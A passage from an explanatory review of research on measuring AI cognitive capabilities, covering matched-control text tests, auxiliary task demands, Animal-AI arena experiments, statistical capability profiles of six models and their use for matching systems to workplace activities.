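| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| o3-mini | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.57 |

GPT-4o was the strongest model overall on the main stories but had the lowest score for the knowledge those stories require. Prunty and colleagues say that a strong main score alongside weak prerequisites can indicate a validity problem. GPT-4o may often have chosen "not enough information" when it knew the answer. Its metacognition score is consistent with this happening on up to 18% of the comprehension and knowledge questions combined. If nearly all of those cases were knowledge questions, they would explain most of its errors on that set. The knowledge score would then measure caution and be a poor guide to what GPT-4o knew about fragile objects.

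Another possibility is that some knowledge questions were ambiguous. Human answers would have helped to settle this, because an adult who disagreed with the answer key would have exposed a bad question. But the researchers left these prerequisites out of the human test to save time, assuming that adults would find them too easy.

An *auxiliary demand*, a requirement that is not part of what a test is meant to measure, can hide an ability. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of always treating a failure as proof that the ability is missing. They note that researchers readily question a model's successes but seldom scrutinize its failures as closely.

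One of their examples closely resembles the popcorn-bag dispute. Language models did well on puzzles that involved changing one string of letters in the same way another had been changed. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did worse. They took this as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. The researchers who had reported the original success replied that the shuffled puzzles required counting positions in the new alphabet, which models did badly without a programming tool. People also have to keep track of positions, but they can look back at the alphabet on the page.

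Unequal preparation can also distort a comparison between people and models. In one study, people beat models on sentences with deeply nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better. Millière and Rathkopf describe two more sources of error that have little to do with the wording of a task. A model may need more computation before it answers, or a general method it has learned may compete with memorised answers. They therefore recommend studying the model's internal workings as well as running careful behavioural experiments.

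Prunty and colleagues cite this objection when they defend their use of text. They say that tests with images, video or a simulated world are more realistic but also require visual perception or control of an interface, which can make a model's reasoning look worse than it is. They offer matched controls, graded difficulty and variation in wording as partial remedies, and accept that models may still find shortcuts.

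This reply works well for demands that both versions share, such as reading the story and choosing from four answers, but less well for demands that come from the inference itself. For example, a double-inference story may take more computational steps than its control, so a model that could make each inference separately might still fail the story because it can't carry out enough steps.

Prunty and colleagues also argue that the models' scores are probably an upper bound on their capabilities, because language models usually do well on multiple-choice text. The format may have lowered people's scores, since the answer could depend on a detail as small as whether someone was watching or looking away. Both points imply that the real human advantage was larger than the measured one. But "upper bound" is too strong, because familiarity with a format does not remove every auxiliary demand, and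 GPT-4o's score of 0.59 on the knowledge questions suggests that the format may have hurt models too.

### Realism and control in a three-dimensional world

In an earlier study, *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024), Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, including Prunty, chose realism instead. They put language models in control of an agent in the Animal-AI arena. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are also long out of date, on 40 tasks, four from each of ten levels of roughly increasing difficulty. Each model tried every task three times. The researchers compared the models' results with existing results from 59 children aged six to ten and from the ten best agents in a 2019 competition.

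At each turn, a model received one image of the arena and replied with short commands to move a number of steps, turn a number of degrees, or write out its reasoning. The models completed some tasks on the first two levels, which involve finding rewards and choosing between them, but only scattered tasks on later levels. The children did better than the models on every level, and no model beat the competition agents in this main experiment.

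The researchers then gave the models a worked example with pictures, to match the two-minute video the children had watched, and retested them on the first three levels. The example made no notable difference overall. GPT-4o improved on levels 2 and 3, while Gemini got worse on both.

Mecattaf and colleagues conclude that the models may lack physical common sense that children have, but several of the limitations they report could also explain the results. A model that turned 180 degrees in one command received no images during the turn, so it could miss a reward to its side. Models often lined up almost correctly with a reward and then walked just past it. They could send at most 30 sets of commands per task, because each set cost money, whereas the children could adjust their movements continuously until time ran out. The children could also learn from one task to the next, while the models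 started every task afresh. The researchers acknowledge that on some tasks the difficulty of steering may have outweighed the difficulty of the reasoning.

When a model fails to fetch a reward from behind a wall, it may have lost track of the reward or steered badly. Comparing the hidden-reward tasks with the easier early levels does not show which, because the layouts also differ. A matched control would use the same wall and route but leave the reward in view. If the model could reach the visible reward but not the hidden one, poor steering would be a much less likely explanation.

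INTUIT gives experimenters this kind of control with less work, since they only have to change a few words. But a model that reads that an ornament has fallen does not have to see it fall, judge its path or decide whether to catch it. Prunty and colleagues plan to compare INTUIT results with similar tests in images, video and interactive tasks. If a model failed the same inference in every format but passed the matched controls each time, there would be much stronger evidence that it lacks the capability, because difficulties with reading, seeing and steering are unlikely to all mask the same ability in the same way.

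## Demand analysis: from test items to capability profiles and jobs

Matched pairs such as INTUIT's can isolate one or two inferences, but an employer choosing an AI system needs to know about many more abilities. In August 2026 Prunty, Marko Tešić, Patrick Quinn, Hernández-Orallo and Cheke published the workplace report, which reuses existing benchmark items and separates the abilities statistically. If a system passes most items that need a lot of knowledge and little planning, but fails most items that need a lot of both, planning is more likely than knowledge to be the weakness. With thousands of items, a statistical model can make such comparisons for several capabilities at once.

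### The margin between capability and demand

Prunty and colleagues assembled 19,535 usable items, mostly text, from 22 benchmarks. The items include planning problems, medical questions and stories about what characters know. Two language models, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, rated how much of each capability every item demands, using rubrics modelled on ADeLe's, and the researchers averaged the two models' ratings.

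For each capability that an item needs, the statistical model calculates a *margin*, the system's capability minus the item's demand:

m = c − λD

Here c is the capability, D is the demand level and λ is the slope, which sets how much harder each extra level makes an item. The researchers fixed λ at 1. A positive margin means the system has more of the capability than the item needs. The calculation leaves out capabilities that the item does not need.

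Most items need several capabilities, so the model has to combine the margins into a single number, z, which it converts into a probability of success, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). One option is to average the margins, so that strengths offset weaknesses. Another is to take the lowest margin, so that the weakest ability decides. Prunty and colleagues use a compromise called a soft minimum:

z = α − (1/τ) log[(1/K) Σ e^(−τm)]

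K is the number of capabilities the item needs. The intercept α makes all items easier or harder by the same amount. The temperature τ sets where the result falls between the average (τ near zero) and the minimum (very large τ). The researchers chose τ = 1.

Take a system with capability 3 in language and 1 in planning, and an item that demands level 2 of each. The margins are +1 and −1. With an intercept of 0, the three rules give different predictions:

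| Rule | z | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths offset weaknesses | 0 | 0.50 |
| Soft minimum, τ = 1 | −0.43 | 0.39 |
| Weakest ability decides | −1 | 0.27 |

The soft minimum can make a task seem easier when it requires an additional capability, which should not happen. If the item needed only planning, the single margin would be −1 and the probability of success would be 0.27. Adding the language demand raises it to 0.39, because the formula averages over however many capabilities the item needs. The effect is probably smaller in the real battery, where most items need at least five of the eight capabilities in the final model.

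To profile a system, the researchers run the calculation backwards, from its passes and failures to its capabilities. They start with a loose assumption that each capability is around 3, then work out which values would best explain the system's results. This gives a range for each capability, which stays wide where the items provide little evidence.

### Profiles of six systems

The table gives the central estimates for three Google systems and three OpenAI systems. None is a current frontier model, so the estimates are more useful as a test of the method than as a guide to what AI can do.

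| Capability | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | o4-mini | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5-nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (facts) | 6.25 | 6.12 | 6.34 | 5.73 | 6.17 | 2.95 |
| Social cognition | 4.79 | 4.18 | 4.42 | 4.18 | 2.59 | 4.32 |
| Language | 5.03 | 4.96 | 2.90 | 4.93 | 2.22 | 4.07 |
| Information integration and control | 4.90 | 5.06 | 2.92 | 2.21 | 4.19 | 2.91 |
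| Episodic memory (events) | 2.67 | 2.93 | 3.23 | 2.98 | 4.51 | 3.06 |
| Action planning and simulation | 4.25 | 2.37 | 1.63 | 0.03 | 1.34 | 2.31 |
| Instrumental reasoning | 1.44 | 1.32 | 1.71 | 2.05 | 1.30 | −0.51 |
| Object permanence | 0.27 | 0.11 | −0.10 | 0.19 | −0.34 | 1.58 |
| *Items answered correctly* | 73% | 68% | 62% | 49% | 56% | 45% |

Prunty and colleagues conclude that the profiles have very similar shapes, strong on knowledge, language and social understanding and weak on planning and reasoning about objects. The estimates broadly support this. Planning, instrumental reasoning (how objects and actions bring about results) and object permanence have the three lowest estimates for every system except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is much better at planning. Among the strengths, the main exception is Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose estimate for factual memory is about half that of the others.

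Comparing capabilities within one system is risky, however, because the researchers do not assume that level 4 on one rubric is as demanding as level 4 on another. If the levels on the factual memory rubric were set too high, every system that passed those items would get a high estimate, and all the profiles would share a peak caused by the rubric. The estimates near 6 also go beyond the evidence, because no item in the final battery reaches level 5 on any capability. They show little more than that the systems rarely fail for lack of facts.

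Comparing systems on the same capability avoids the problem of unequal rubrics. The clearest difference is in planning, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 4.25 and the next best system scores 2.37. But some of these comparisons need checking. GPT-5-nano has the highest estimate for episodic memory (memory for events) and Gemini 3.1 Pro the lowest, although Gemini answered far more items correctly overall. Comparing their answers on items that mainly require episodic memory would help show whether Gemini has a real weakness or the statistical model has attributed its failures to the wrong capability.

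### Matching profiles to jobs

To find out what work requires, the researchers surveyed employees in six fields, from warehousing to programming, and kept 410 responses after quality checks. Each person chose the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18, such as problem solving, checking or building rapport. For each activity, they equipped an imaginary "robot helper" by picking five capabilities and dividing 100 points among them. Planning, factual memory, working memory, language and procedural memory (knowing how to do a learned task) received the most points for nearly every activity.

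The suitability score is an average of a system's capabilities, weighted by these points:

log S = Σ wc,

where w is each capability's share of the points. For an invented activity that is 60% planning and 40% language, Gemini 3.1 Pro would score 0.6 × 4.25 + 0.4 × 5.03 = 4.56, and GPT-4o-mini would score 1.99.

This ranks the two systems but does not predict whether either would succeed, because the employees rated how important each capability is, not how much of it the work demands. Someone who schedules team meetings and someone who schedules an airline's crews might both give planning 60 points, and a system would get the same score for both jobs. Prunty and colleagues would have preferred to rate real work tasks with the same rubrics as the test items, but few employers have suitable collections of tasks. They therefore recommend using the score to choose what to pilot, not to replace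 the pilot.

Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first for all 18 activities and Gemini 3 Flash second. Adjusting how far strengths could offset weaknesses changed which system came first for only one activity, administration, and only at the most extreme setting. The lower rankings are less certain. Once the researchers accounted for uncertainty in both the profiles and the survey, only about six of the 15 pairs of systems had clearly separate scores on a typical activity.

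These results weaken the practical case for profiles a little. The two winners also had the highest plain accuracy, so an employer choosing among these six systems could have picked the same ones from a leaderboard. Profiles could still help the employer decide which work to hand over. The researchers combined suitability with importance and ranked research, administration and data analysis highest. That ranking relies on comparisons between capabilities, though, so the problem of unequal rubrics affects it too.

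Prunty and colleagues raise further problems with the survey. People rarely notice automatic abilities such as object permanence, so they may underrate them. An AI system may also do a job differently from a person. Programmers rely on planning and procedural memory, for example, while an AI system may code successfully by matching patterns. They also note that the profiles describe models on their own, whereas employers increasingly use models with tools and external memory. Software that tracks what is happening in the background could make up for a model's poor object permanence.

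### Language models as raters

The method uses language models to rate the tests that language models take, and Gemini 3 Flash was both a rater and one of the six systems profiled. Prunty and colleagues argue that the two roles are separate because a rater only applies a rubric that human experts designed. They also say research has established that language models agree well with experts at this kind of work.

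The first part of the reply addresses the simplest worry, that a model might mark its own answers, but a rater's weaknesses could still affect its ratings. If a model overlooks that a story depends on an object nobody can see, it may rate the demand for object permanence at 0. The statistical model would then attribute any failure to some other capability. The second part has weaker support because the two studies the researchers cite are about judging chatbots' conversations. ADeLe's check against human raters is more relevant, but it used different rubrics.

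Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, suggest a way to tie demand levels to human performance. They collect items with known human success rates, estimate how the world population would do on each, and convert each estimate into a difficulty level. This would give the scales a basis outside the raters' judgement, although the method uses a language model to adjust for differences between the people tested and the world population.

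### Dropped and merged capabilities

The researchers began with 18 capabilities and dropped two because the raters did not agree on them. An agreement score of 1 means both raters ranked the items in the same order, and 0 means their rankings were unrelated. The score was 0.09 for attention and inhibitory control and −0.03 for prospective memory (remembering to do what one had planned). Among the 16 capabilities they kept, it ranged from 0.38 for mental simulation to 0.81 for theory of mind.

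Prunty and colleagues defend the weaker ratings by noting that, for every capability they kept, the raters were within one level of each other on at least 74% of items. This is not much reassurance, since the figures for the two capabilities they dropped were 79% and 82%. When most items get similar ratings, two raters can be close on nearly all of them and still disagree about which are harder. Dropping the two capabilities was reasonable, but it leaves the profiles incomplete, because employees had given them about 7 of every 100 points.

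The researchers reduced the other 16 to eight because many of their demands rise and fall together. Hard items tend to need a lot of several capabilities at once, so the statistical model cannot identify which one caused a failure. The researchers combined working memory, cognitive flexibility, metacognition and pattern recognition into "information integration and control", and made three similar mergers. They say the mergers reflect which demands occur together in the items, and that the merged abilities may still be distinct.

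Merging abilities into groups hides differences that could matter to an employer. When the researchers calculate suitability, they give every ability in a group the group's estimate. A system that can keep track of a lot of information but rarely notices its own mistakes would therefore get the same figure for working memory and metacognition. Separating the two would take matched pairs like INTUIT's rather than more items of the same kind.

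### Recovering known profiles

Nobody knows a real system's true capabilities, so the researchers tested the method on 20 simulated agents. They gave each agent a random profile, used the formulas above to generate its answers, and then tried to recover the profile from those answers. The correlation between true and recovered values ranged from 0.76 for instrumental reasoning to 0.92 for factual memory.

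They also used the simulations to choose the model's settings. They picked τ = 1 because it gave the best result for whichever capability was hardest to recover, so the choice is not evidence that real tasks combine abilities in this way. An agent's intercept is hard to separate from its overall capability level, because raising all its capabilities by one and lowering its intercept by one leaves every prediction unchanged. The correlation between true and recovered overall levels was only 0.12 when each agent had its own intercept, but 0.98 when all the agents shared one.

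Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated agents obeyed the same assumptions as the model that analysed them. The simulations therefore show that the method works if those assumptions are true, but not whether they are true. The agents' capabilities also ranged only from 1.08 to 4.60, while 18 of the 48 estimates for real systems fall outside that range, including most of those for factual memory and object permanence. Capabilities were harder to separate in the real data than in the simulated data, especially planning, instrumental reasoning and object permanence. The weaknesses that the report emphasises are therefore among its less certain findings.

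A stronger test would be to hide some of the items, estimate the profiles from the rest, and check whether the profiles predict the results on the hidden items. Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test for ADeLe, but their predictor did not use the capability profiles.

### One ability or many

Factor analysis, a standard method in psychology, gives a much simpler account of what language models can do. Researchers collect many models' scores on many tests and look for the fewest factors that would explain why the scores vary together. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two early studies. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, found three factors in the scores of 29 models: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Ilić and Gignac later found a general ability that affected every benchmark, plus a narrower factor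 for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used data from 156 models and ten benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation, which may make eight or 18 capabilities seem unnecessary.

The ADeLe Team answers that these results depend on which models and tests the researchers sample. If every model in a sample can write grammatical English, that ability explains none of the differences between them, and factor analysis will not find it. The same is true of an ability that every model lacks. A narrow set of tests can also hide distinctions, and the team notes that one study with a two-factor result relied mostly on reasoning and mathematics benchmarks. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) supports the point about sampling because its larger analysis split broad factors such as language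 understanding into finer skills, including one for long documents.

The team also argues that it is inconsistent to say that models have only one to three capabilities and that their abilities are "jagged", meaning excellent in some areas and poor in others. But both can be true if all models are strong and weak in the same areas. One general factor can then account for most of the differences between them, while each remains jagged by human standards. The six workplace profiles look somewhat like this. A single factor may be enough to choose between similar models, but it will not reveal a weakness they all share.

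The workplace report's results also depend partly on which systems and test items were sampled. The ADeLe Team criticises an index from the research group Epoch AI because its scale shifts as new models and benchmarks are added. Similarly, because of the shared intercept, adding or removing a system can shift the overall level of the other workplace profiles. The relative strengths and weaknesses within a profile should be more stable, but the eight capabilities themselves depend on which items were in the battery.

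Other groups also start from a list of abilities, but choose different ones. In the Google DeepMind report *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose ten faculties and suggest scoring a system on each by the percentage of adults it outperforms. They warn that such tests cannot replace trials in actual use. The OECD has its own scales, which experts use to assign levels to AI systems directly. The ADeLe Team considers this method simpler and useful for policymakers, but less robust than estimating capabilities from test results.

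### People and wider systems

A profile describes one system, but most employees who use AI will work alongside it. Hernández-Orallo, Cheke and five co-authors address this issue in "The next Turing tests" (*Science*, August 2026). According to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), they propose evaluating AI from three standpoints. *Diversity* concerns whether a system has the right strengths and weaknesses for a role, which is close to what the workplace report tries to measure. *Partnership* concerns whether working with the system empowers people or makes them over-reliant and less skilled. *Systemicity* concerns whether using it benefits society as a whole, not only the user.

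Prunty and colleagues hope to profile human workers on the same scales, so that employers can divide work between people and AI. This could help with part of the partnership question by showing where one side's strengths cover the other's weaknesses, but it would not show how either changes once they work together. A customer service team might start with a well-matched system and, after a year of accepting its drafts, become worse at spotting its mistakes. To detect that, an evaluator would have to follow the team over time and compare it with a similar team working without the system.
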